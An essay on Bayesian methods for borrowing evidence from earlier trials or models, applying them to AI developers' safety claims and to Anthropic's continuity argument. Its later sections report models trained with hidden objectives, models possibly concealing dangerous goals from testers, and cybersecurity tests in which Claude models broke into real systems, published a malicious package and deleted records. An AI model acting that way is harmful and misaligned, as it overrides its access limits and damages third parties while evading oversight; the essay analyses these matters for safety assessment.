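It is also a commensurate prior with v = 2τ². The three methods thus differ mainly in how the user expresses doubt about the source. The user can also check a proposed discount with the formula. For example, counting 1,000 earlier tests at half weight, with a failure rate of 5%, means assuming that τ is about 0.5 percentage points.

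These formulas treat failure rates as normally distributed, which is inaccurate for rates close to zero. Banbeta and colleagues instead put the MAP prior on the logarithm of the odds.

### Why the spread is hard to estimate

The number of sources limits how well researchers can estimate τ, so more tests per source help only up to a point. If five models with exactly known failure rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 1.2 to 5.7 points. Because the ceiling depends on τ², it could be from about 276 tests down to 12.

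Limited testing adds noise to the observed rates. If every model had a true rate of 5% and was tested 200 times, the observed rates would still vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The analysis has to separate this noise from real differences between models.

The leukaemia trials that Banbeta and colleagues analyse show how large the uncertainty can be. Four Dutch-Belgian trials between 1988 and 2004 gave their control patients essentially the same treatment, and complete remission rates were 77.7%, 82.5%, 86.3% and 81.9%. Subtracting chance variation from the spread in these rates gives an estimate of about 3 points for τ. At that value, the 1,741 control patients would be worth at most about 130 patients in a new trial. But a 95% interval for τ runs from roughly 1 to 13 points, so that maximum could be anywhere from about 1,100 patients down to 7.

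With a single source, the data contain no information about τ until the new results arrive, and even then they provide only one gap, between the source and the new results. Zhang and colleagues note that the posterior is then sensitive to the prior chosen for τ. A developer who picks a prior concentrated near zero has assumed most of the similarity that the analysis was meant to assess.

### The robust MAP prior

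The robust MAP prior adds a second component in case the sources turn out to be irrelevant:

p(θ) = w × p_source(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ)

The weight w is the prior probability that the source is relevant, and the vague component spreads its probability widely. When the new results arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weight according to how probable each component made those results:

new w = w × m_source / (w × m_source + (1 − w) × m_vague)

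Here m_source and m_vague are the probabilities of the new results under the source and vague components. If the results are very improbable under the source component, its weight falls and the vague component gets most of the weight.

In the safety example there is only one source, so the simplest version uses its full posterior, Beta(1, 1,001), as the source component. Let the vague component be the flat Beta(1, 1) and give each a weight of one half. The flat component makes every number of failures from 0 to 300 equally probable, at 1/301 or 0.33%. The source component gives a probability of 76.9% to no failures, 17.8% to one, 4.1% to two and 0.94% to three. The updated results are:

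| Failures in 300 | Weight on the source | Probability that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 83.1% |
| 4 | 39.3% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 20.0% |

The claim meets the 95% standard with at most 2 failures, compared with at most 6 under full borrowing. Any fixed discount between about 0.33 and 0.47 would lead to the same decisions.

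In the row for three failures, the weight on the source rises from 50% to 74%, even though the new model failed at a rate of 1% and the source never failed in 1,000 tests. This happens because failure rates of 40% or 90% are as likely as 1% under the flat component, which leaves very little probability for any particular small count. The source component also gives three failures a low probability, but a higher one than the flat component does, so its weight increases.

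If the developer replaces the flat component with a more realistic one, Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%, the analysis borrows less. The claim then passes only if there is at most one failure, and the chance of a false claim when the true failure rate is 1% drops from 42% to 20%. Making the vague component vaguer can therefore weaken the protection it is supposed to provide.

### Why moderate drift is the most dangerous

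The chance that the new model passes depends on its true failure rate:

| True failure rate | No borrowing | Robust mixture | Full borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 42% | 97% |
| 1.5% | 1.1% | 17% | 83% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 6% | 61% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 20% |

Every row from 1% down shows false safety claims. The robust mixture works well against large drift. At a true rate of 3%, the new model will usually fail about nine times, and it has a 98% chance of failing at least four times, which is enough to push the weight on the source below one half. At a true rate of 1%, however, the expected number of failures is three and the chance of four or more is only 35%, so in most cases the analysis keeps relying on a source that no longer applies.

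Adaptive borrowing is most dangerous when drift is moderate, so that the new model exceeds the limit but not by enough for 300 tests to reveal it. Very small drift does little harm because the new model is still within the limit, and very large drift shows up in the new tests. No adaptive method can avoid this problem, because it can detect a conflict with the source only from the new results. If those results were enough to settle whether the new model resembled the source, they would nearly be enough to assess the new model on their own.

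Testing the new model more narrows the dangerous range. With 1,000 tests, as many as the source had, the robust mixture allows 7 failures. False claims fall to well under 1% when the true failure rate is 2%, but they still occur 22% of the time when it is 1%, compared with 3% without borrowing.

### A large comparison of the methods

The most extensive comparison of these methods for borrowing treatment effects is the simulation study by Fauvel and colleagues. Quinten Health's *Study of Operating Characteristics of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (2025), produced under a contract with the European Medicines Agency, gives the full account. For each of the six drugs, the researchers kept the adult results fixed and simulated new trials ranging from the size of the adult trial down to about a sixth of it. They set the true effect to the adult effect, half of it or zero,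 and also ran up to 33 values of drift for each case. For the three main effects, they usually simulated 10,000 trials per setting. A trial succeeded if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5%.

These are the type I error rates for Botox with 58 patients in each arm, where the planned rate was 2.5%:

| Method | Setting | Type I error |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | – | 2.9% |
| Power prior | Discount 0.25 | 4.3% |
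| Power prior | Discount 0.5 | 9.0% |
| Normalised power prior | Average prior discount 0.5 | 8.3–9.2% |
| Robust mixture | Weight 0.1 | 4.1% |
| Robust mixture | Weight 0.5 | 13.0% |
| Robust mixture | Weight 0.9 | 28.8% |
| Test-then-pool | Difference test at the 10% level | 35.3% |
| Full pooling | – | 35.3% |

The settings mattered more than the choice of method. The commensurate power prior had error rates of 2.8% to 3.2%, about the same as with no borrowing, which suggests the priors chosen for it allowed very little borrowing. With another common prior, the computations often failed to converge.

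Test-then-pool and an empirical Bayes power prior, which chooses the discount that best fits the new data, are both meant to adapt, but they had exactly the same error rate as full pooling. In the Botox example, the adult effect was 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and the standard error in the smaller new trial would be about 0.2. Under full pooling, the trial succeeds if the new estimate is above about 0.08. The empirical Bayes method starts to discount an unfavourable result only when the estimate falls below about −0.02. A trial with an estimate that low fails even under full pooling, so the discounting doesn't prevent any false conclusions.

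Adapting the amount borrowed can also make a larger trial less likely to succeed, even when the drug works. For belimumab, a lupus drug, this happened with the empirical Bayes method and one form of test-then-pool when the true effect was half the adult one. A larger trial made the disagreement with the adult results clearer, so these methods borrowed less, and the loss of that data outweighed the gain from extra patients.

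Fauvel and colleagues found that the methods adapted only to a limited extent. In the cases they compared, no method borrowed a radically different amount when the new effect matched the adult one than when there was no effect. They suggest choosing settings under which the borrowed data are worth fewer patients than the new trial contains. By that standard, the discount in the safety example would have to be less than 0.3.

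They also compared the accuracy of the estimates at similar type I error rates. The simple power prior and the robust mixture generally did best, while test-then-pool and a related method that sets the discount from a p-value did worst. The power prior's success surprised them because it cannot adapt. They attribute this to methods with the same error rate having borrowed similar amounts after any adaptation. Quinten Health regards better estimates as the main benefit of borrowing. When drift is small, the reduction in random error outweighs the bias.

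The study is a limited guide for AI developers. It covered treatment effects from randomised trials and did not adjust for patient characteristics. It also combined multiple adult trials into one source, so it did not test the MAP prior with several separate sources.

### Choosing the settings of a robust prior

The weight w is supposed to express how likely the source is to be relevant, but in practice researchers often adjust it until the error rate is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues describe a drug for which the Chinese regulator required a separate study because the global trial had included no Chinese patients. There were scientific reasons to give the global results a high weight. To keep the type I error rate at 20%, however, the designers had to reduce the weight to 0.3, which taken literally means they thought the global results were probably irrelevant.

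The same thing happens in the safety example. With the flat vague component, the number of failures allowed changes only at certain weights:

- Below about 5%, the new model may not fail at all, as without borrowing.
- From 5% to 38%, it may fail once.
- From 38% to 81%, it may fail twice.
- From 81% to 96%, it may fail three times.

A developer who wants to keep false claims below 20% when the true rate is 1% therefore has to set the weight on the source under 38%, however similar the models seem. Banbeta and colleagues report that analysts typically give the vague component a weight of about 10%. In this example, that would leave 90% on the source and produce false claims 65% of the time.

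Zhang and colleagues propose discounting the source component so that the weight keeps its meaning. In the safety example, the developer could leave the weight at 50% and count the source as 200 tests instead of 1,000. The claim would then pass with at most one failure, which also keeps the rate of false claims just under 20%. This reflects the more plausible belief that the source is probably relevant but not identical to the new model.

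They prefer to do this with a MAP prior, in which τ controls how much the source data are discounted. Computing time has been the obstacle, because finding suitable settings means calculating the error rate for many combinations. To reduce it, they divide the possible values of τ into intervals, each corresponding to borrowing about one more patient. The MAP prior then becomes a weighted mixture of power priors, one for each number of patients borrowed, and a formula gives the posterior. They report that finding settings with the desired error rate and power usually takes minutes. A user can also plot the probability of borrowing 10, 50 or 200 patients before and after the new results, which is easier to discuss with a regulator than a prior for τ. They caution against putting much probability on borrowing one patient or fewer, because the source component would then largely duplicate the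 vague one.

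## What medicine requires of borrowed evidence

Every borrowing method requires a judgement about how far to trust the source, and that judgement can rest only partly on the data. In medicine, statisticians have written conditions that a source should meet, and regulators have added requirements for planning and reporting. They still disagree about how much extra error is acceptable.

### Pocock's six conditions

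In 1976 the British statistician Stuart Pocock published *The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials*, which gave six conditions for adding old control patients to new ones:

1. The historical controls received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that the new controls receive.
2. They took part in a recent study with the same rules on who could enter.
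3. The researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way.
4. Important patient characteristics, such as age and severity of disease, have a similar distribution in both groups.
5. The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else gives a reason to expect different results.

The last condition nearly states exchangeability in plain language. Pocock's example was a new trial that recruits patients faster than the old one, which could mean that doctors are now selecting different patients.

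Even closely matched trials can produce different results. In 1977 Pocock reported on 19 pairs of consecutive trials that had used the same treatment. In four pairs the death rates differed at the 2% significance level, though chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference on average. Britain's Medical Research Council used one treatment from its fifth trial in acute myeloid leukaemia as the control in its sixth, and the results for that treatment differed between the two trials at the 1% level.

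Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) write in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* that few sources meet all six conditions exactly. They replace the pass-or-fail list with questions about how the two studies measured outcomes, which patients each enrolled, and whether the disease or its treatment has changed. The answers help researchers decide whether to pool the data, adjust them, or discard the source. Hatswell and colleagues would pool without adjustment only when both sets of controls come from essentially the same study.

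One worked example is the cancer drug cetuximab. A trial in 329 patients with colorectal cancer compared the drug alone with a combination treatment, so it could not show whether either was better than standard care. Other researchers later collected the records of 66 patients who had received standard care at the trial's three largest centres. Two gaps limit what looks like a well-matched source. The researchers had not published the patients' characteristics. The only outcome they had was survival, so nobody could use these patients to judge the response rate, which was the trial's main outcome.

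### Historical and randomised controls compared

*Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) examined six therapies that researchers had tested with both kinds of control, including coronary artery surgery and a hormone for preventing miscarriage. Of the 56 trials with historical controls, 44 (79%) found the new therapy better, compared with only 10 (20%) of the 50 randomised trials.

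The treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial. Most of the gap arose because the historical controls generally did worse than the randomised ones, so a therapy looked good beside patients who would have done badly anyway. Where Sacks and colleagues could adjust for known differences between the patients, the results barely changed, which suggests that nobody had recorded the important differences.

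Some of the extra favourable results may have been right, since Sacks and colleagues noted that many randomised trials were too small to detect a useful benefit. The historically controlled trials also relied entirely on historical controls, which is more extreme than adding some to a randomised control arm. But the errors were mostly in one direction, so more trials of the same kind would not have averaged them out.

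### What the FDA asks for

The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026 and invited comments until 13 March. As of early December, it does not appear to have issued a final version. The guidance is not binding and would not be binding when final.

A company that wants to borrow evidence should first explain why a trial without borrowing is not feasible and why the source is relevant. Many of the FDA's tests of relevance resemble Pocock's: similar patients, treatment conditions and outcome measures, recent data, and no important change in usual care. The FDA also prefers sources in which researchers compared randomised groups, because borrowing a difference between two arms usually requires fewer assumptions than borrowing the result of one arm.

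Pocock's conditions apply to a source that someone has already chosen. The FDA also wants to know how the company chose it. The company should set its rules for including sources before it searches for them, list the sources it left out and explain why, and include evidence that counts against the treatment. In some cases the FDA sees an advantage in choosing the borrowing method before anyone involved knows the source results. These rules address a problem that no discount can fix, which is that a source picked for its good results will tend to look better than it is.

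The FDA also often expects companies to discount borrowed evidence, but it does not prescribe a method. A company should justify the settings of its chosen method and report the prior's effective sample size across the whole plausible range of outcomes, including the average and maximum. If the method adapts to the new results, the company should recalculate the effective sample size after the trial.

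The trial also needs a success criterion, typically a minimum posterior probability that the benefit exceeds some threshold. The FDA describes three ways to set it:

- **Type I error.** The company picks the required probability so that a useless drug passes at most 2.5% of the time. The FDA considers this suitable when the prior contains little or no outside information, or when the Bayesian method only helps to run a complex trial.
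- **The posterior itself.** If the posterior probability of benefit is 98%, the probability of no benefit is 2%, and the company and the FDA decide whether that is low enough. This can suit a trial that borrows, but only if the prior accurately reflects all the outside evidence.
- **Consequences.** The criterion takes account of the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a useful one.

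*Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) defends keeping the type I error limit for priors without outside information, because such an analysis works much like a conventional one and there is no compelling reason to change the standard. Companies are less clear about when the limit applies. The biotechnology trade group BIO asked the FDA to explain when it expects error calibration, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*.

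When the company and the FDA agree not to use the type I error limit, the company runs simulations instead. It draws a true effect from a "design prior", simulates a trial with that effect, and analyses the trial with the "analysis prior" it intends to use in the real one. After many repetitions, it can calculate how often the trial succeeds and what share of the successes are correct. The FDA wants companies to consider several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

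The agency advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows. It argues that calculating error for a drug with no effect contradicts a prior that assumes an effect, and that adaptive methods borrow less when the observed effect is small. The second argument is weak for small trials. In the Botox simulations by Fauvel and colleagues, two adaptive methods had the same error rate as full pooling. The first argument is hard to reconcile with another part of the guidance, where the agency asks companies to simulate conflict between the prior and the data, "including no effect in the target population". The success rate in that simulation is the type I error rate, so a company following the guidance would still calculate it, though it would not have to keep it below 2.5%.

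After the trial, the company should report the results under several degrees of borrowing, assess whether the prior conflicted with the trial data, and supply its code. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the borrowed evidence.

### Strict error and average error

On the strict view, a useless treatment must have at most a 2.5% chance of passing whatever the truth about the control patients. The alternative is to average the chance over the values that the control patients' true mean might take. Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the classical type I error*, propose this average as an additional measure for trials that borrow:

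average type I error = ∫ Pr(success | θ, no effect) p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the true mean of the control patients and p(θ) is the design prior. The strict standard applies to each value of θ separately. Best and colleagues prove that when a trial borrows only controls and uses the same prior for design and analysis, the average error stays at the planned level. The result is exact for normally distributed data and approximate in large samples for other kinds. Roughly, the increase in error from drift in one direction is balanced on average by the decrease from drift in the other.

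Calderazzo and colleagues give an example with 20 patients in each arm and a prior equivalent to 10 historical controls. If the true control mean varies according to the prior, a useless treatment passes about 2.5% of the time, the same as without borrowing, and the average power to detect an effect of one standard deviation rises from 88% to 93%. But if the current controls do far better than the historical ones, the false positive rate approaches 100%.

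Someone who holds the strict view would reject this design because the trial will have only one actual amount of drift, and a low average over other possibilities does not protect the patients who later receive a useless drug. The 2.5% also depends on the prior's assumptions about how control groups vary, and those assumptions are in doubt.

Someone who averages the error rate over the prior would accept the design if the prior fairly summarises the evidence. The error rate is high only at control means that the prior makes very unlikely, and a limit that covers every conceivable value would rule out the design because of those cases. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that strict control would also remove the gain in power in many designs. Best and colleagues add that people who focus on strict error control consider only the bias from borrowing and ignore the reduction in random error.

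*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) leaves regulators to decide case by case how far to relax the limit. Their decision should depend mainly on how confident they are in the prior.

### Why an average is only as good as its prior

Best and colleagues calculated the average error for a trial in Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, that borrowed placebo patients. Each row of the table is an assumption about the true placebo results, and each column is one way of analysing the trial:

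| Design prior | No borrowing | Analysis with MAP prior | Analysis with robust MAP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.5% | 48.5% | 45.6% |
| Sceptical | 2.5% | 13.4% | 8.8% |
| MAP | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Robust MAP | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

The trial that uses the MAP prior has an average error of 48.5% under a very vague design prior. That figure is probably too high, because such a prior puts most of its weight on placebo results that nobody would expect. The 13.4% figure is harder to dismiss. The average is 2.5% when the MAP prior is used for both design and analysis, but this shows only that the analysis is consistent with its own assumptions.

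Röver (2025), in *Calibrated borrowing*, argues for averaging and accepts this dependence. In his example, 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average, but only 85.6% of the time when the true value is three standard deviations from the prior mean. If true values vary twice as much as the prior assumes, the average drops to 91.4%. Röver considers the figures for single true values uninformative and recommends trying different design priors instead. His example is mild, however, because the prior is worth one observation and there are nine new ones, which limits how much a wrong prior can affect the result.

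Balancing errors also fails when researchers borrow the treatment effect itself. A prior that favours the treatment can only make a useless treatment more likely to pass. Best and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a drug has no benefit and the trial nevertheless succeeds. In their example, a children's trial borrows from adults through a robust mixture prior, and a drug with zero effect would pass 33.2% of the time. If the drug has a 15% chance of having no effect, the probability of a false success is 0.15 × 33.2%, or about 5%. If the adult results alone serve as the design prior, the chance of no benefit is 0.004%, and the probability of a false success falls to 0.001% for the same trial and analysis.

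An AI developer who borrows an earlier model's failure rate is in the same position. In the earlier safety example, the developer could claim a failure rate below 1% with no failures in 300 tests without borrowing, up to two with the robust mixture and up to six with full borrowing. The next table gives the probability that the new model exceeds the limit and the developer calls it safe:

| Assumption about the new model's failure rate | No borrowing | Robust mixture | Full borrowing |
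|---|---|---|---|
| It follows the posterior from the source model | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| Every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| It is 1.5% for one model in ten and 0.1% for the rest | 0.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| It is exactly 1% | 4.9% | 42% | 97% |

In the top row, about 95% of the models over the limit would pass under full borrowing. The method looks almost perfectly safe there because the source posterior gives the new model only a 0.004% chance of exceeding the limit, which makes the figure tiny.

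The second row is misleading for a different reason. A flat prior is less cautious than it sounds because most of the rates it covers are so high that 300 tests would easily reveal them. It gives little weight to rates of 1% or 2%, where false claims are most likely. A useful design prior has to put realistic weight on moderate drift.

The third row does this. The developer makes a safety claim only when the posterior probability of exceeding the limit is below 5%, so fewer than 5% of its claims would be false if the analysis prior were right. With one model in ten at 1.5%, about 8.5% of the claims are false under full borrowing, compared with 1.9% under the robust mixture and 0.2% without borrowing.

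The one-in-ten figure is invented for the example, and a real calculation would need evidence about how often successive models differ by that much. Medicine has some evidence of this kind, such as Pocock's 19 pairs of trials. Averaging is reasonable where such a record exists and covers cases like the new one. Without such a record, the average mostly reflects the developer's opinion that the models are similar, and the strict figure is safer to use.

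### Fixing the extra error in advance

A compromise is to decide beforehand how much the error rate may rise. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider (2022), in *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation*, do this for trials with one arm. They start from the error rate α of the ordinary test and the higher error rate α_B that results from full borrowing. The researchers choose a weight w between 0 and 1, and the permitted error rate is

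α_w = (1 − w)α + wα_B

They then run the ordinary test at that level. The error rate rises linearly with the weight, from no borrowing at zero to full borrowing at one. This makes the weight easier to interpret than the discount in a power prior, which has no simple relation to the error rate.

In the safety example, α is 5% and α_B is 97%. A weight of 0.1 permits an error rate of about 14%. Allowing even one failure would raise the rate to 19.8%, above that limit, so the rule stays the same as without borrowing. Any weight from about 0.16 to 0.4 allows one failure. A developer who proposed a weight of 0.5 would have to defend a permitted error rate of 51%, which is much harder than defending a statement that the old tests count for half.

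The researchers can also let the weight depend on how well the old and new results agree. The formula then no longer gives the exact error rate, but they can cap the rule at a fixed limit.

For two-arm trials, Calderazzo and colleagues apply such limits to each possible result in the current control arm. They calculate the significance level at which an ordinary test would reach the same decision as the borrowing analysis. If that level is above 7.5%, they use 7.5%, and if it is below 1%, they use 1%. Any treatment that passes would therefore also pass an ordinary test at the 7.5% level, so the error rate cannot exceed 7.5% however large the drift. The lower limit restricts how much power is lost when the drift is in the other direction. A second version gradually returns to the ordinary test when the old and new controls differ greatly.

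The limits barely reduce power when the source is good. In the trial with 20 patients per arm and no drift, power is 88.5% without borrowing, 94.6% with full borrowing and 94.3% with the limits. If the true control mean varies as the prior predicts, the average error is still about 2.4%. The design therefore does well when judged by average error, and the limits reduce its worst-case error from nearly 100% to 7.5%.

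The theorem of Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still applies, so an ordinary test at the 7.5% level has at least as much power. The source mainly provides a reason to tolerate an error rate above 2.5%, and the calculation cannot determine whether that reason is good enough. Calderazzo and colleagues chose 7.5% only as an illustration. In a real trial, the researchers and the regulator would have to agree on the limit before seeing the results, based on what they know about how similar the two patient groups are.

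## How developers use evidence from their own earlier models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in its risk reports that a new model is probably safe partly because similar earlier models showed no signs of danger. It calls this a continuity argument. A drug company that borrows evidence has to tell the regulator how much weight it gives the old results, but Anthropic relies on judgement and doesn't state a weight.

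### The continuity argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic considered whether the model had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning aims that it would pursue across many situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. The company gave three reasons for thinking it did not. Its usual training process is unlikely to produce such a model, its tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals, and Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic considered none of these reasons sufficient by itself.

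The first reason appears under the heading "Prior expectations", and it does the job of a prior distribution. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Customers had used earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. These included Claude Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor.
2. If any of those models had been coherently pursuing dangerous goals, warning signs would probably have appeared.
3. None appeared, so Anthropic's training process tends to produce models without such goals.
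4. Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities, so it very probably lacks such goals too.
5. If its goals were only slightly worse, testers would probably have noticed.

Anthropic warns that nobody can use this argument to declare all its future models safe. The argument works only if the company has experience deploying a model with similar training, that model is not dramatically less capable than the new one, and researchers inside and outside the company have looked for significant warning signs in it and found none.

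These conditions serve the same purpose as Pocock's six conditions for historical controls, but they are harder to check. A statistician can compare the entry rules of two trials line by line, but there is no agreed measure of how similar two training processes are, or of when a difference in capability becomes dramatic. Anthropic also acknowledges that the conditions don't rule out tampering with the training data, which could change a model's goals even if its training methods and capabilities stayed the same.

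Anthropic supports the argument with experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. One model misbehaved in some settings but not in others. Models trained to lie about certain information usually admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily confessing. This evidence is also borrowed, because the experiments mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, all less capable than Opus 4.6.

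### Whether earlier models could have hidden dangerous goals

Much depends on the second step, that a dangerous model would have shown warning signs. Let p be the probability, before any evidence, that a model has dangerous goals, and let q be the chance that people would have seen signs of them by now. If nobody has seen any, and a harmless model never produces false alarms, the probability falls to

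p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If q is 99%, a clean record reduces the probability to 0.1%. If q is 90%, the result is 1.1%, and if q is 50%, it is 5.3%. If q is zero, the probability stays at 10%.

Anthropic argues that q is high. In its *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the company wrote that models up to Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide such goals across a high volume of use. It concedes that a model could in principle decide that getting caught is too risky and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. For a model like that, q is close to zero. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that any model up to the level of Opus 4.6 would have adopted this strategy without "intermediate failures" that revealed the danger. It is also somewhat reassured by limited interpretability work, in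 which researchers examine a model's internal activity.

The reply about intermediate failures is reasonable, but it relies on the same assumption of continuity as the argument it supports. It assumes that the ability to conceal goals develops gradually, so that models that tried and failed would come before any model that succeeded. This is less plausible the more successive models differ, especially after a large increase in capability.

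Someone also has to see the warning signs and recognise them. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not find the incident until August, although the model had not tried to conceal what it did. The record of the break-in was already in the company's files when it published its report on Opus 4.6 in February.

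Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had run about 141,000 tests with unintended internet access and noticed neither the access nor the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review. (Anthropic describes these as test runs in which it believed the model could have obtained access.) Mowshowitz doubts that a company with this record can be sure it would notice a dangerous model.

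The objection is stronger against rare failures than against goals that affect a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic's first search of those 141,000 runs found six in which a model attacked real systems. Someone who read 10,000 of the runs at random would have had only about a 36% chance of finding any of the six, but would almost certainly have seen signs of a goal that visibly affected one run in a thousand. The missed break-ins are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would overlook a pervasive, visible problem, but they do undermine using a clean record to rule out rare problems.

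### A discount without a number

In April, Anthropic wrote that it gave the continuity argument "less overall weight" than before because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. Anthropic still considered the argument valid because the aspects of development that matter most for alignment had changed less. It also wrote that Mythos Preview's greater capability significantly limited the company's confidence in the experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

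Anthropic gives evidence from earlier models less weight when they are less similar to the new one, as a statistician does with a power prior, but it doesn't state the weight as a number, and the estimated risk depends on that number. Suppose the company had released ten earlier models, all without dangerous goals, and started with a flat prior on the share of its models that have such goals. If each earlier model counts with weight a, the chance that the next model has dangerous goals is 1/(2 + 10a). That is 8% at full weight, 14% at half weight and 25% at a weight of 0.2.

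Even 8% is higher than most people would call "very low". Ten clean models can't support that rating alone, so most of the confidence must come from a prior belief that such goals are unlikely or from tests of the new model. As with the ceiling on the MAP prior, a million more conversations with Opus 4.5 would not change this, because it would still be only one example of what the training process produces.

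A calculation that is kinder to Anthropic starts from the 10% used above. Let r be the chance that the new model matches its predecessor in this respect. If it does not match, its probability of having dangerous goals returns to 10%. The table gives the result for a predecessor with a clean record:

| Chance that the new model matches the old | Signs would appear 99% of the time | 90% of the time | 50% of the time |
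|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The risk in the bottom row can't fall below 5%, however closely people watched the predecessor. In the first column, it is more than four times the risk in the middle row. Someone who reads only that the argument now has less weight can't tell which row applies.

Readers cannot isolate the effect of the reduced weight from the overall rating either. The rating went from "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 to "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview. It also reflects improvements in testing and Anthropic's reasons for caution about the new model: it was more capable, people used it with less supervision, and the company had found errors in its own training and testing processes.

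The size of a capability gap also depends on the measure. Anthropic's August risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could replace the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The index suggests that experience with Mythos 5 should apply almost fully to Model 2, while the test suggests that it should count for substantially less.

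### The rating that Claude Opus 5 inherited

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes its tests and their results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", the rating the company had already given Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies, so it concluded that the risk was no higher.

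Under this argument, a new model is safe enough if the source model is safe enough and the new one is no worse in any respect that matters, even if the two are very different. The logic is sound, but the conclusion can be no more reliable than the source's rating. Fable 5's rating was an update of Mythos Preview's, which rested partly on experience with Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, so a mistake early in this chain affects every later model.

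Anthropic tested Opus 5 directly, and it had the best overall score of any Claude model on the company's automated alignment audit. During internal use, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored showed the model trying to get around restrictions to finish a task, a rate similar to that of Mythos 5. These tests mainly show how Opus 5 compares with other Claude models. To conclude that its risk was "very low", and not just "no worse than Fable 5", Anthropic had to borrow its estimate of Fable 5's risk.

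On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Fable 5 system card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. The original "low" was probably a drafting error. But neither term has a probability attached, so readers could not have worked out from the evidence which one was right.

Anthropic used another ranking of its models to decide which tests to skip. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran only automated tests on Opus 5. It skipped sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that measure how much the model improves people's performance. It did so because Mythos 5, which it judged stronger in this field, had not crossed the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons.

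The evidence for that judgement was mixed. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic gave more weight to Opus 5's weaknesses on long, open-ended projects, and illustrated them with an experiment in which a model had 24 hours to run a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second. If both models had an even chance of finishing on each run, this pattern would still occur one time in eight.

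The order in which a test ranks two models can reverse when the test is updated. On a virology test in July, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results from an updated version of the test, on which Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably regards differences of this size as unimportant, but that means the test can't establish which model is stronger.

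The ordering mattered in practice because Anthropic placed tighter biological safeguards on Mythos 5 than on Opus 5. Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 more capable than either, and brought the experts back rather than rely on the earlier results. None of them rated the model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic therefore borrows the most evidence when it believes a model is less capable than its best one, which is sensible if it has ranked the models correctly.

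### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July, six days after the date on the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three sets of tests. It later added the January incident with Opus 4.6. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

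Anthropic's later assessment describes what happened:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with a name like that of the fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
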